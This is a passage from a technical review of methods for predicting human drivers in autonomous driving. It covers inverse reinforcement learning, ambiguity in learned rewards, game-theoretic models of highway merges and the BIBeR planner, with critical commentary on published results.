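| Full SocialTraj, 120 steps | 0.37 m | 0.95 m |

On HighD, a set of German highway recordings, the full system's errors were 0.24 m and 0.62 m, compared with 0.31 m and 0.76 m for the strongest baseline. The 120-step version takes 40% less computing time but is less accurate than that baseline on both datasets.

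Estimating the angle reduces the average error by only 3 cm compared with fixing it at 45°, and this gain is hard to interpret. A network trained with a constant angle would learn to ignore it, so all three constants should give similar errors. The 5 cm spread between them suggests either that the researchers fixed the angle only after training, which would increase the errors of those versions, or that results vary considerably between training runs.

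The benefit of knowing the ego vehicle's plan may also be overestimated. Both datasets record human drivers but not their plans, so the "plan" has to come from what the car in the ego role did next. If that car completed a merge, its path already contains some information about whether the other driver made room.

#### Is the angle a stable trait?

Zhou and colleagues assume that a driver's orientation stays constant during a short interaction. In their merging example, however, within several seconds the estimate for the car in the target lane starts near 0°, rises towards 135° and falls towards 22.5° after the other car has merged. An estimate that changes this quickly reflects the current manoeuvre more than a lasting preference. It may still help prediction, but it is weak evidence of how the driver will behave at the next ramp.

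An angle of 135° is also hard to interpret. It multiplies the driver's own reward by −0.71, so the driver would count a personal delay as a benefit. In the example, the car was travelling slowly, at about 7 m/s. Zhou and colleagues interpreted this as making room, but slow traffic ahead could produce the same motion.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects more broadly that a single angle cannot distinguish reckless drivers from selfish ones. A reckless driver cares little about anyone's outcome, including their own, while a selfish driver cares a lot about their own and little about others'. The paper also points out that drivers usually don't know another driver's destination, so any concern for others can realistically cover only things like safety and comfort.

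A driver may brake for a merging car out of concern for the other driver or out of fear of a collision. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) therefore estimates altruism and each agent's own reward together, using observations of several groups of agents.

### Different rewards can fit the same driving

We can infer only the product of precision and reward from a driver's choices. An ordinary driver with a precision of 0.2 behaves exactly like one with a precision of 1 who scores yielding at −0.2 and holding at −0.6. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether a driver is careless or nearly indifferent between yielding and holding.

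Assuming the wrong precision does no harm if the software uses the learned reward with that same precision. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that the error only rescales the learned reward and leaves its ranking of behaviours unchanged. But the scale matters if engineers add a term to the reward by hand. A penalty of 2 for crossing a solid line has five times as much effect on the log odds at precision 1 as at precision 0.2.

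Other ambiguities can change the forecast. Rawat and Rust point out that using the logarithm of an action's observed probability as its reward always reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly. For B's response to a merging car, this gives −0.13 for yielding and −2.13 for holding. The difference is still 2, but the new reward favours braking whenever a car comes down the ramp, without explaining why B's driver yields.

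Now suppose B reaches a ramp that continues as a separate lane, so the other car never comes close. The original reward predicts yielding with probability 0.27, because braking would have no benefit. The copied reward still predicts 0.88, even though both rewards fitted the original recordings equally well.

More generally, if h(s) is any number assigned to each traffic situation s, the following reward produces the same behaviour as R:

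R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × expected h(next situation) − h(s)

Here a is the action and γ is the discount on later rewards. The change adds a bonus for reaching a situation and subtracts it on leaving. These terms cancel only if actions lead to the same situations as before. Skalse and Abate prove that, without further restrictions on the reward, a good fit on one road guarantees nothing about another where actions have even slightly different effects. This weakens the main argument for preferring rewards to copied behaviour on unfamiliar roads.

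Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features can help by ruling out many alternatives. However, Hu, Sun and Tomizuka (2019) warn in *Generic Prediction Architecture Considering both Rational and Irrational Driving Behaviors* that a weighted sum may be too simple to describe real driving. A neural network avoids that limitation but allows many more rewards that fit equally well.

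Rawat and Rust describe two other remedies. Engineers can set the reward of one action in advance for every situation, such as 0 for holding speed, but a wrong value would distort the other rewards without worsening the fit. They can also observe the same drivers in sufficiently different environments. Recordings from both ordinary ramps and ramps that become separate lanes would distinguish B's two rewards, if drivers want the same things in both places.

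The learned reward also depends on what the model assumes each driver knows. Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, obtained markedly different rewards in simulation when they stopped assuming that the participants knew one another's actions in advance. Suppose B's driver brakes because he expects another car to pull out, but it waits. A model that assumes he knew it would wait will wrongly attribute his braking to generosity.

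### Habit, inattention and attitudes to risk

A driver may brake at every ramp out of habit, without considering whether another car needs the gap. The software will then infer that the driver strongly wants to keep away from other cars or help them, and will wrongly predict that the driver won't brake when neither reason applies.

Inattention causes more dangerous errors. If B's driver has not seen the ego vehicle, the driver still expects no penalty for holding speed, and yields with probability 0.27 even if the ego vehicle merges. If one driver in ten is inattentive in this way, the overall probability of yielding to a merge falls from 0.88 to 0.82, which raises the expected penalty for merging ahead from 12 to 18.

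Lowering the precision to 0.76 would reproduce the 0.82, but it would give the wrong probabilities for more dangerous merges. Suppose the gap is so small that holding speed has a reward of −10. At precision 1, the Boltzmann formula gives a probability of only 0.0001 that B holds speed. If one driver in ten is inattentive, the true probability is 0.07, about 600 times as high. The formula gives worse mistakes lower probabilities, but a driver who has not seen the danger cannot respond to it.

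A driver's choice also depends on their attitude to risk. The −3 for holding speed could represent a minor fright that is sure to happen or a 10% chance of something ten times worse. The standard model treats these as equal because it uses only the average reward. In the second case, a cautious driver might yield more often, while a driver who ignores small risks might hold speed.

### Allowing for other drivers and other rewards

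One response is to make the model of behaviour more realistic, for instance by including people's attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which this reduced errors in the learned reward, but they also cite theoretical work showing that software cannot reliably learn both what people want and how they make mistakes from the same behaviour, even with a preference for simple explanations. For example, a driver who doesn't slow down near another car may not mind being close to it, or may mind but have failed to look.

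Hu and colleagues instead combine a reward model with a neural forecaster, which is trained on recorded driving and can reproduce behaviour that no reasonable reward would explain. They add the trajectory with the highest reward to the forecaster's samples, then sample again, giving trajectories with higher rewards more probability. In one roundabout scene, this reduced the share of samples that ended in a collision from 70% to 30%. They deliberately kept some collisions to warn that the other driver might behave badly. The right share of collisions is uncertain, though, because they set the mixture by hand in this test and did not compare the 30% with how often drivers actually collide.

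Software can also keep a posterior distribution over rewards, a belief updated with Bayes' rule, instead of choosing one reward. The posterior can be calculated exactly only in a few special cases, so *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates it. A planner can then choose actions that do well on average over the plausible rewards, or give extra importance to the worst outcomes.

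Suppose B's driver is equally likely to be ordinary or bold, so the probability that B yields to a merge is 0.63. Another car then merges in front of B, and B holds its speed. A bold driver does this with probability 0.62 and an ordinary one with probability 0.12. The probability that the driver is bold rises to 0.84, and the probability that B will yield to the ego vehicle falls to 0.46. If the other car had waited and B had held its speed, these probabilities would not have changed, because both types of driver behave the same way when nobody merges.

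A posterior shows how uncertain the reward is, but it cannot distinguish between rewards that predict the same choices. Their relative odds stay the same however much data the software collects. The posterior also covers only the kinds of driver that engineers have included. If the model assumes that every driver has seen the ego vehicle but B's driver has not, holding speed looks like boldness, and the software may expect that driver to hold speed again after noticing the next car.

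## Predicting drivers who predict each other

The ego vehicle can use a reward to predict how car B's driver will respond to a known action. At precision 1, an ordinary driver yields with probability 0.88 if the ego vehicle merges and 0.27 if it waits. But B's driver often has to act before knowing whether the ego vehicle will merge, so the driver's choice depends on what they expect it to do. The ego vehicle's choice also depends on what it predicts B's driver will do. Each prediction therefore needs the other as an input, and the two rewards provide no starting point.

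Game theory handles this mutual prediction by looking for pairs of choices that are consistent with each other. A merge can have more than one such pair.

### The merge as a game

A game needs rewards for both drivers. Suppose the ego vehicle gets 2 if it merges and B yields, −3 if it merges and B holds speed, and 0 if it waits. B's rewards are the same as before.

| | B yields | B holds speed |
|---|---|---|
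| Ego vehicle merges | Ego 2, B −1 | Ego −3, B −3 |
| Ego vehicle waits | Ego 0, B −1 | Ego 0, B 0 |

With these rewards, merging is worthwhile if B yields with a probability above 0.6, compared with 0.9 under the penalties in the earlier planning example. These rewards represent what B's driver might think a typical merging driver wants, so they can reflect less caution than the penalties the ego vehicle plans with.

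A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no driver gains by changing strategy alone. "Merge and yield" is one, because B's reward would fall from −1 to −3 if it held its speed, and the ego vehicle's reward would fall from 2 to 0 if it waited. "Wait and hold" is another, because B would lose 1 by yielding and the ego vehicle would lose 3 by merging.

The third equilibrium is mixed: each driver chooses at random with set probabilities. B yields with probability 0.6 and the ego vehicle merges with probability 1/3. The ego vehicle's expected reward for merging is then 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, the same as for waiting, and B's expected reward is −1 whether it holds speed or yields.

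The mixed equilibrium is an implausible forecast. It predicts that the ego vehicle merges while B holds speed in 13% of cases, and that both hesitate in 40%. It also changes strangely with B's reward. If B's driver disliked close cars twice as much, B would still yield with probability 0.6, and only the ego vehicle's probability of merging would change, from 1/3 to 1/6.

*A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that both drivers can benefit from a merge, so it is not a zero-sum game. It also treats safety as a shared constraint, so each driver's permitted actions depend on the other's. Once the ego vehicle had moved over, B would no longer be permitted to hold its speed. This is convenient for planning, but it excludes the possibility that B's driver has not looked and holds speed anyway.

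A small change in rewards can abruptly change the set of equilibria. Suppose B's reward for holding speed in front of a merging car rises from −1.1 to −0.9. B now does better by holding speed than by yielding, whatever the ego vehicle does, so "merge and yield" is no longer an equilibrium. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that small changes in reward weights can switch the predicted behaviour from yielding to aggressive merging. According to the same survey, an early merging game by Kita explained human merges better than a fixed rule about acceptable gaps, so the approach still has some empirical support.

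### What each driver knows, and when

Game models differ in what they assume about the drivers' knowledge and timing.

| Model | What each driver knows or assumes | Order of moves | Prediction for the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Both know both rewards and correctly expect the other's strategy | Neither sees the other's choice first | Merge and yield, wait and hold, or the mixed equilibrium |
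| Stackelberg | The leader knows the follower's reward, and the follower sees the leader's action | The leader moves first | Merge and yield if the ego vehicle leads; wait and hold if B leads |
| Level-k | Each assumes that the other reasons one step less | Neither sees the other's choice first | Depends on both drivers' levels |
| Quantal response | Both know both rewards and correctly expect how often the other picks each action, mistakes included | Neither sees the other's choice first | At precision 1, B yields with probability 0.71 and the ego vehicle merges with probability 0.64 |

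When drivers plan several seconds ahead, a strategy can be either a fixed trajectory or a rule for reacting to the other car. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) computes an open-loop equilibrium, in which each driver follows a fixed trajectory, because modeling reactions at every step would take too much computation. In a feedback equilibrium, each driver follows a reaction rule instead. If the autonomous vehicle brakes unexpectedly, a feedback forecast adjusts the other car's predicted path, while an open-loop forecast leaves it unchanged.

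#### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, the leader can choose the outcome it prefers, knowing the follower will adapt. This removes the ambiguity if both drivers agree on who leads. Engle and colleagues object that the model favours one driver unfairly, which can make the leader too aggressive and everyone else too cautious.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2019) assigns the roles of leader and follower using rules of the road. The vehicle nearer the intersection leads. If they tie, the vehicle on the right leads, and if that doesn't settle it, the one going straight does. Because drivers react with a delay, the follower cannot see the leader's current action, so it picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If B is the follower, it yields, because its worst outcome is then −1 instead of −3.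 If the ego vehicle is the follower, it waits.

If both vehicles act as followers, B brakes and the ego vehicle waits. Four cars that reach a crossroads together also all wait, since each has another on its right. In simulations, Li, Yao and colleagues break such deadlocks by letting each stopped car edge forward with some probability. The first car to move is then nearer the exit and becomes the leader.

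#### Levels of reasoning

Level-k models limit how far drivers reason about each other. A level-0 driver ignores other drivers' decisions, a level-1 driver chooses the best response to a level-0 driver, and so on. In the version used by Li, Yao and colleagues, a level-0 driver treats other vehicles as stationary obstacles.

Suppose that at level 0 the ego vehicle merges and B holds speed. At level 1, the ego vehicle waits and B yields. At level 2, the ego vehicle merges and B holds speed again, and the pattern repeats. Two drivers at the same level therefore always choose incompatible actions. Actions are compatible only if one driver's level is odd and the other's is even.

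The ego vehicle can estimate the other driver's level by raising its belief in whichever level best predicted the last acceleration.

#### Allowing for mistakes

Quantal response equilibrium applies the Boltzmann formula to both drivers at once. If p is the probability that B yields and q is the probability that the ego vehicle merges, then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(5p − 3)))

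B's expected gain from yielding is 3q − 1, and the ego vehicle's expected gain from merging is 5p − 3. At precision 1, applying the formulas in turn from any starting guess leads to p = 0.71 and q = 0.64. This is the only solution because each pass through both formulas shrinks the difference between two guesses by at least a sixteenth.

The model has a single solution only if drivers make mistakes fairly often. Above a precision of about 1.25, it has three solutions again. At precision 2, B yields with probability 0.98, 0.54 or 0.12, depending on the solution, so the model no longer gives a definite forecast.

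Even the single solution describes pairs of drivers badly, because it treats their choices as independent. It predicts that the ego vehicle merges while B holds speed in 18% of cases and that both hesitate in 26%, but each of these outcomes occurred in only 2% of the 100 recorded merges in the earlier example. Real drivers avoid such outcomes largely by watching each other, which a game with one simultaneous choice leaves out.

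Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, relax the assumption of perfect rationality in another way. They penalise drivers for departing from a reference behaviour, so the probability of an action is proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of its scaled reward. If B's driver has a reference probability of 0.3 of yielding and the ego vehicle merges, a penalty weight of 1 makes the probability of yielding 0.76 instead of 0.88. They increase the weight in risky situations, which keeps drivers closer to the reference behaviour.

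### When drivers expect different equilibria

"Merge and yield" and "wait and hold" are both safe, but a driver following one can collide with a driver following the other. If the ego vehicle expects B to yield and B's driver expects the ego vehicle to wait, the ego vehicle merges, B holds its speed, and both get −3. With the opposite expectations, B brakes while the ego vehicle waits, and the gap goes unused. If each driver were equally likely to expect either equilibrium, independently of the other, each mismatch would occur in a quarter of encounters.

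*How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022) suggests that driving interactions are hard because drivers have to agree on who goes first. Vehicles with identical software can still fail to agree. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites news reports of autonomous vehicles from one company blocking each other at narrow intersections and in parking lots. Two identical vehicles in a symmetrical situation make the same choice, but they can pass only if they choose differently.

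#### Rules for choosing one equilibrium

One standard rule is to pick the equilibrium that is better for everyone. This rule cannot select an equilibrium in the merge, because the ego vehicle prefers "merge and yield" and B prefers "wait and hold".

Another rule, risk dominance, compares the equilibria by how much each driver would lose if they alone deviated from it. Multiplying the two losses gives 2 × 2 = 4 for "merge and yield" and 3 × 1 = 3 for "wait and hold", so the rule narrowly favours merging. If the ego vehicle's reward for merging in front of a car that holds speed were −5 instead of −3, the second product would be 5 and the rule would favour waiting.

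Engle and colleagues choose the equilibrium that minimises a combined cost for all vehicles. They obtained four equilibria for one simulated merge, ranging from aggressive to over-cautious, by changing the importance of each vehicle and the penalty for driving close together. If the combined reward in the example is (1 − α) times the ego vehicle's reward plus α times B's, "merge and yield" scores 2 − 3α and "wait and hold" scores 0, so the choice switches when α passes 2/3. Two manufacturers with different values of α could program their cars to predict different outcomes, and human drivers have not agreed to any value.

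#### Working out what the other driver expects

B's driver may hold speed out of boldness or because they think the ego vehicle will wait. At precision 1, a bold driver facing a merging car holds speed with probability 0.62, and an ordinary driver who expects the ego vehicle to wait does so with probability 0.73. If the ego vehicle then makes its plan obvious, the ordinary driver will probably yield and the bold one probably won't.

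In *How Shall I Drive?*, Ren, Elliott and colleagues (2019) estimate both the other driver's intent and what that driver believes about the autonomous vehicle's intent. They assume that the driver picks at random among the equilibria as the driver sees them, then look for the combination of intent and belief that best explains the observed action. They describe a Waymo vehicle that got stuck at an intersection because human drivers on the other road never stopped completely, so it kept inferring that they wanted to go first.

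Software can also infer which equilibrium is developing. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020) keeps several candidate equilibria, updates their weights with Bayes' rule, and acts on the one with the largest weight. A car using this method would start merging too early, after first observing B brake, just as it would with a planner that considers only the most likely intention.

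Qi and colleagues' controller chooses whether to go first or second as it observes the other car's motion. It represents this choice with a number called an opinion, which is positive for going first and negative for going second. It estimates the other car's opinion from whether that car is driving in the upper or lower half of its speed range, and pushes its own opinion the opposite way. If this push is strong enough, even a tiny difference between two otherwise identical cars grows until one goes first and the other second.

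In simulated ramp merges, the controller merged safely in all 100 trials against cars with a randomly chosen fixed speed, and in all 100 against cars running the same strategy with a random bias. However, the simulated cars could change speed instantly, and every opponent would accept one of the two safe outcomes. The guarantee does not cover a driver who has not noticed the ego vehicle.

In a separate test, two robot arms completed their task in all 20 trials with the opinion-based controller, but in only 11 of 20 when one arm always had priority. With fixed priority, the second arm kept waiting even when the first could not move.

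### Learning rewards for a cut-in game

A cut-in is a lane change into a small gap that forces the car behind to react. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) models this as a game between a driver who can cut in or stay in lane and a driver in the next lane who can yield or maintain speed. The first driver is the leader in the game, and both drivers choose with quantal response probabilities.

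Song used the German highway recordings in highD, selecting situations in which the gap in the next lane was 1.0 to 4.5 seconds and the two cars' speeds differed enough to make overtaking attractive. About 21.5% of these situations ended in a cut-in within three seconds. Song used inverse reinforcement learning to learn the rewards from features such as safety, comfort and efficiency, giving extra importance to the rarer cut-ins.

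In the table, precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted. This precision is unrelated to the precision β in the Boltzmann formula.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rewards, basic features | 46.7% | 33.4% | 75.1% |
| With added risk indicators and feature combinations | 51.0% | 24.0% | 76.4% |
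| With recent history as well | 42.0% | 49.0% | 72.1% |
| Core features with simulated outcomes | 5.3% | 26.0% | 66.4% |
| Physics-based benchmark | 4.4% | 39.0% | 59.8% |

The best precision and the best recall come from different models. In 1,000 such situations, with 215 cut-ins, the most precise model would correctly predict about 52 cut-ins and raise 50 false alarms, while the model with the best recall would correctly predict about 105 and raise 145 false alarms.

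The contrast between 51.0% and 4.4% precision overstates the benefit of learning the rewards. The benchmark, a game that a different Wang and colleagues published in 2022, was designed for lane changes in general and calibrated on American highway data, where its accuracy was above 91.5%. Its scores are also inconsistent with the stated share of cut-ins, 21.5%. A model that found 39% of the cut-ins would have a precision of 9.7%, not 4.4%, even if it wrongly flagged every driver who stayed. Random guessing would have a precision of 21.5%, which is a better baseline for the learned models. Their precision is about twice that, although always predicting "stay" would be more accurate than any of them, at 78.5%.

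The results are also weak evidence of whether drivers reason strategically. In the three better models, the reward for cutting in is the same whether the other driver yields or maintains speed. The predicted reply therefore doesn't affect the decision, and the model reduces to an ordinary Boltzmann choice by one driver. Testing the game would require a reward that depends on the reply, as the ego vehicle's reward does in the merge.

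Song interprets the learned feature weights as drivers' priorities. But several weights, including the one for safety, are exactly 2.000, the largest value that training allowed, so their true size is unknown. The model is also designed to overestimate the probability of a cut-in, so a planner would have to recalibrate that probability before using it to calculate expected penalties.

### Who reacts to whom in recorded traffic

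Nash and Stackelberg models assume different timing, and recorded traffic can show which is more common. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,879 interactions from six datasets: INTERACTION, highD, inD, rounD, Waymo and nuPlan.

They first looked for pairs of vehicles that would come into conflict if each kept its speed and followed its lane. They kept a pair if at least one vehicle then changed speed unusually sharply. To time each change, they compared the vehicle's speed with a reference that allowed for bends and stop lines. A change began when the difference rose above 0.3 m/s and stayed there for at least 400 milliseconds.

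They classified an interaction as concurrent if all the changes fell within 400 milliseconds, sequential if one vehicle changed clearly before the other, and one-sided if only one vehicle changed. Pooling their published shares, weighted by the number of interactions, gives the following figures.

| Interaction | Number | Concurrent | Sequential | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 6,313 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
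| Merging | 3,296 | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Crossing or opposing paths | 2,270 | 43% | 47% | 10% |

The share of concurrent changes ranges from 34% for conflicting paths in rounD to 59% for merges in INTERACTION. The order in sequential interactions was usually stable, reversing fewer than two times in 80% to 100% of cases. Li, Nie and colleagues conclude that simultaneous and leader–follower models each suit some interactions.

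Timing is weak evidence for either model, however. A game is simultaneous if neither driver sees the other's choice before choosing, even if their cars change speed two seconds apart. B may also brake before the ego vehicle simply because both are approaching the same queue. This looks like leading and following, although neither driver responded to the other.

The researchers also tested for responses directly, by checking whether the second vehicle made a new speed change within two seconds of the first. On average across the datasets, it did so in 41% of the pairs they could assess. This figure doesn't measure the chance that a driver reacts, because the total leaves out vehicles that never responded and includes those that had already begun to change speed. The total also appears to count each pair in both directions. If so, a pair in which one vehicle clearly changed speed before the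 other adds one response and one vehicle that was "already changing", which would keep the figure near one half whatever the drivers were doing.

About 64% of the detected responses came within 400 milliseconds, which is very fast for a driver who has to notice a change and act on it. Many of these drivers were probably anticipating the other car or reacting to something else. The method can also miss deliberate responses. If B's driver sees the ego vehicle and decides to hold speed, the method detects no change, so a merge in which the ego vehicle slows and waits looks one-sided.

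### Testing a calibrated game at city intersections

If mutual anticipation matters, a model that includes it should predict drivers better than the same model without it. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using traffic from four intersections in Washington, D.C.

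In a differential game, drivers choose steering and acceleration from a continuous range instead of a short list of actions. Each driver in this model minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost covers speed, lane position, smoothness, the gap to the car ahead and predicted conflicts. Ten parameters describe each driver, including preferred speed and a delay in perceiving other vehicles.

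The solver starts with every vehicle driving towards its destination as if it were alone, then corrects all the plans together until they hardly change. It finds a local equilibrium, so it may miss better strategies very different from the ones it has found. When several equilibria exist, the starting plans affect which one it reaches. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) improves one driver's plan at a time instead, but its convergence proof also covers only a local equilibrium.

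Khakpour and colleagues fitted their game's parameters to 819 vehicles, and the game reproduced the vehicles' positions with an average error of 1.00 m. The error was 1.03 m when each driver instead responded to fixed predictions of the others, and 1.05 m when all drivers minimised their total cost. Because these errors are so similar, the game's accuracy does not show that the drivers anticipated one another.

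The differences were clearer when the researchers predicted vehicles they had left out of the fitting. They gave each vehicle the average parameters of drivers making the same kind of movement, and supplied its route but not its final position. The table gives the average position errors from ten rounds of this test.

| Model | Vehicles with a nearby partner | Vehicles without one |
|---|---|---|
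| Nash game | 7.62 m | 7.16 m |
| Independent drivers | 8.09 m | 7.23 m |
| Cooperative drivers | 8.04 m | 7.31 m |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 8.55 m | 8.10 m |
| SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator | 10.68 m | 11.72 m |

The comparison with independent drivers is the most informative, because the two models differ only in how the drivers' plans depend on each other. The game's advantage was 0.47 m for vehicles with a partner and 0.07 m for those without one, as expected if mutual anticipation is the cause. The gain is modest, at about 6%. On a separate set of 96 vehicles, the models' position errors did not differ significantly when both models were given each vehicle's final position.

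Most of the remaining error was in timing, partly because the recordings did not include the traffic signals. For a merge, the passing order matters more than the average distance. With the end point given, the game predicted the order correctly for seven of the eight pairs in which one driver had to accept a gap, but eight pairs are too few to establish how reliable it is. The calculation also took 1.9 seconds for two vehicles, which is too slow for a planner that has to update its forecast several times a second.

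The recordings contained few of the close encounters in which a game should be most useful. Crossing vehicles usually stayed so far apart that the penalty for a predicted conflict had almost no effect, so the data could not show how much drivers cared about avoiding one. Khakpour and colleagues therefore simulated 93 closer encounters. With the conflict weight at 100, 43% ended in a collision. Raising the weight to 1,000 reduced this to 12%, and adding a much larger penalty for contact and a higher steering weight reduced it to zero. They chose these settings to make the simulated traffic safe, so the absence of collisions is not evidence that human drivers would avoid them. In a tight merge, the forecast of whether B brakes would depend largely on a number that could not be estimated from the recordings.

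## Combining weights, probabilities and rewards

A forecast can draw on past errors, probabilities and rewards together because the methods that use them often share one formula. Each candidate has a starting number, which the software multiplies by an exponential and then rescales:

new numberᵢ = starting numberᵢ × exp(scoreᵢ) / Z

As before, Z makes the new numbers add up to 1. The main difference between the methods is the score in the exponent.

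| Method | Starting number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting | Old weight | −rate × loss |
| Bayes' rule | Previous belief | Logarithm of the likelihood |
| Boltzmann rationality | Equal for all actions | Precision × reward |
| Reward with a reference behaviour | Reference probability | Reward ÷ penalty weight |

The last row describes the game in *Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games* (Lidard, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which Liu and colleagues later extended. The game's penalty keeps drivers close to a reference behaviour learned from data, just as a term in the exponential update keeps the new weights close to the old ones. Drivers follow only the game when the penalty weight is zero, and increasingly imitate the reference behaviour as the penalty weight grows.

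### From weights to probabilities

Exponential weighting becomes Bayes' rule if the loss is the log loss, −ln P(action | i), and the rate is 1. The numerator for candidate i is then

wᵢ × exp(−1 × lossᵢ) = wᵢ × exp(ln P(action | i)) = wᵢ × P(action | i)

and dividing by the sum of the numerators gives Bayes' rule. van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski (2018), in *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning*, point out this equivalence, and also that squared error corresponds to log loss for normally distributed errors.

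In the merging example, the weights used absolute error, while the belief assumed normally distributed errors. Each update depends only on the difference between the two candidates' exponents. At the first observation, car B braked at 0.8 m/s², and this difference was 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 for the weights and 2 × (0.8² − 0.2²) = 1.2 for the belief, so both put 0.587 on yielding. When B braked at 1.4 m/s², the differences were 2 × (1.4 − 0.4) = 2.0 and 2 × (1.4² − 0.4²) = 3.6, so the weight on yielding rose to 0.913 and the belief to 0.981.

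The first match would have occurred for any braking x between 0 and 1.0 m/s², because both differences equal 4x − 2 in that range. Above 1.0, the absolute-error difference stays at 2.0 however hard B brakes, while the squared-error difference keeps growing. At 3.0 m/s², the squared-error difference is 10, which multiplies the odds of yielding by about 22,000, compared with 7.4 for absolute error. Choosing a loss therefore means assuming something about how often large errors occur.

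Weighting by absolute error at rate 2 also applies Bayes' rule, but it assumes that errors follow a Laplace distribution with a scale of 0.5 m/s², which produces large errors more often than a normal distribution does. If drivers' braking varied in this way and 0.3 were the right starting probability, the chance that B yields would be 0.913. Engineers have to check the error distribution against recorded driving before treating a weight as a probability.

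Log loss also improves the regret guarantee. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the Bayesian mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best of N forecasters by at most ln N, regardless of the number of rounds. With four forecasters, this bound is about 1.4.

Other losses may have no such interpretation. Tong and colleagues describe their Squint weights as a Bayesian update, with a prior for each city's model and an "evidence" term, but that term measures how far a model has outperformed the mixture, not how probable the observed traffic was under that model. A Squint weight of 0.9 on the Boston model therefore does not mean that the model has a 90% chance of being correct.

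### How BIBeR reweights a forecast

Bayesian Iterative Best Response (BIBeR), which Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Driving is a Game*, starts with a neural forecast and adjusts it using rewards. Every 0.1 seconds, the software goes through these steps:

1. **Predict the other vehicles.** A neural forecaster called LAformer produces five trajectories for each nearby vehicle, with a probability for each. They reach four seconds ahead and are marginal forecasts.
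2. **Generate candidates for the ego vehicle.** A rule-based generator called SPDM produces 128 trajectories at various speeds, some of which change lanes. All of them start with equal weight.
3. **Check for conflicts.** The software finds which pairs of trajectories would collide or come too close. It does this only once, because the trajectories themselves never change.
4. **Reweight the candidates.** The software multiplies each candidate's weight by exp(confidence × reward). It updates the ego vehicle first and then the others in turn, using the latest weights of the vehicles they might conflict with.
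5. **Repeat.** After ten rounds, the ego vehicle follows its highest-ranked candidate.

Suppose the forecaster gives B a 0.587 probability of yielding, and the ego vehicle plans to merge. B's driver then gets a reward of −1 for yielding and −3 for holding speed. The table shows the result of one update and the expected penalty for merging ahead. Merging behind has a penalty of 10.

| Confidence | Probability of yielding | Expected penalty for merging ahead |
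|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.587 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 0.635 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 0.795 | 21 |
| 1 | 0.913 | 9 |

At full confidence, the ego vehicle would merge ahead after seeing B brake only once. The result, 0.913, is also the weight that "yield" reached after the second observation in the earlier example. The exponents differ by 2.0 in both cases. In the earlier example, the difference came from B braking at 1.4 m/s², but here it comes from the engineers' assumption that B's driver dislikes close cars, without any new action by B.

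#### How the software sets the confidence

For each of the other vehicles, BIBeR uses Bayes' rule to compare how well the original and reweighted forecasts explain that vehicle's recent motion. It represents each forecast by its most probable trajectory. Suppose the original forecast favoured holding speed and the reweighted one favoured yielding, with equal initial confidence in both. If B then brakes at 0.8 m/s², confidence in the reweighting rises from 0.5 to 0.77, assuming the same noise as before.

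In the worked update, however, "yield" is the most probable trajectory both before and after reweighting, so the two explanations are identical and the confidence stays the same whatever B does. Even when the explanations differ, the evidence may build up slowly, because the "yield" and "hold" positions are only 5 mm apart after 0.1 seconds.

### Results in simulated traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR in closed loop on the nuPlan simulator, which scores each drive from 0 to 100. A serious failure, such as causing a collision, can reduce the score to zero. Otherwise, the score depends on progress, comfort, speed and whether the ego vehicle leaves enough time to avoid a collision. In the tests below, a model trained on human driving controlled the other vehicles. The interactive test consists of 30 lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic.

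| Planner | Interactive lane changes | Difficult scenes | Routine scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIBeR | 70.03 | 75.72 | 87.36 |
| BIBeR with constant-velocity filter | 66.04 | 76.25 | 89.57 |
| SPDM alone | 63.40 | 75.01 | 88.53 |
| PDM-Hybrid, an earlier planner | 54.28 | 72.15 | 89.44 |

On its own, SPDM chooses among its trajectories by assuming that other vehicles keep their current velocity. It beats PDM-Hybrid by 9.1 points on the lane changes, so more than half of BIBeR's 15.8-point lead comes from the generator. The forecasts and reweighting add another 6.6 points. On routine scenes, BIBeR scores slightly lower than SPDM.

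BIBeR's 6.6-point advantage in the lane changes came from keeping safer margins. It kept an adequate time to collision in 26 of the 30 scenes, compared with 20 for SPDM, and avoided causing a collision in 29, compared with 28. It made slightly less progress and drove less smoothly, meeting the comfort limits in only 22 scenes, compared with 28 for SPDM. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only 30 scenes.

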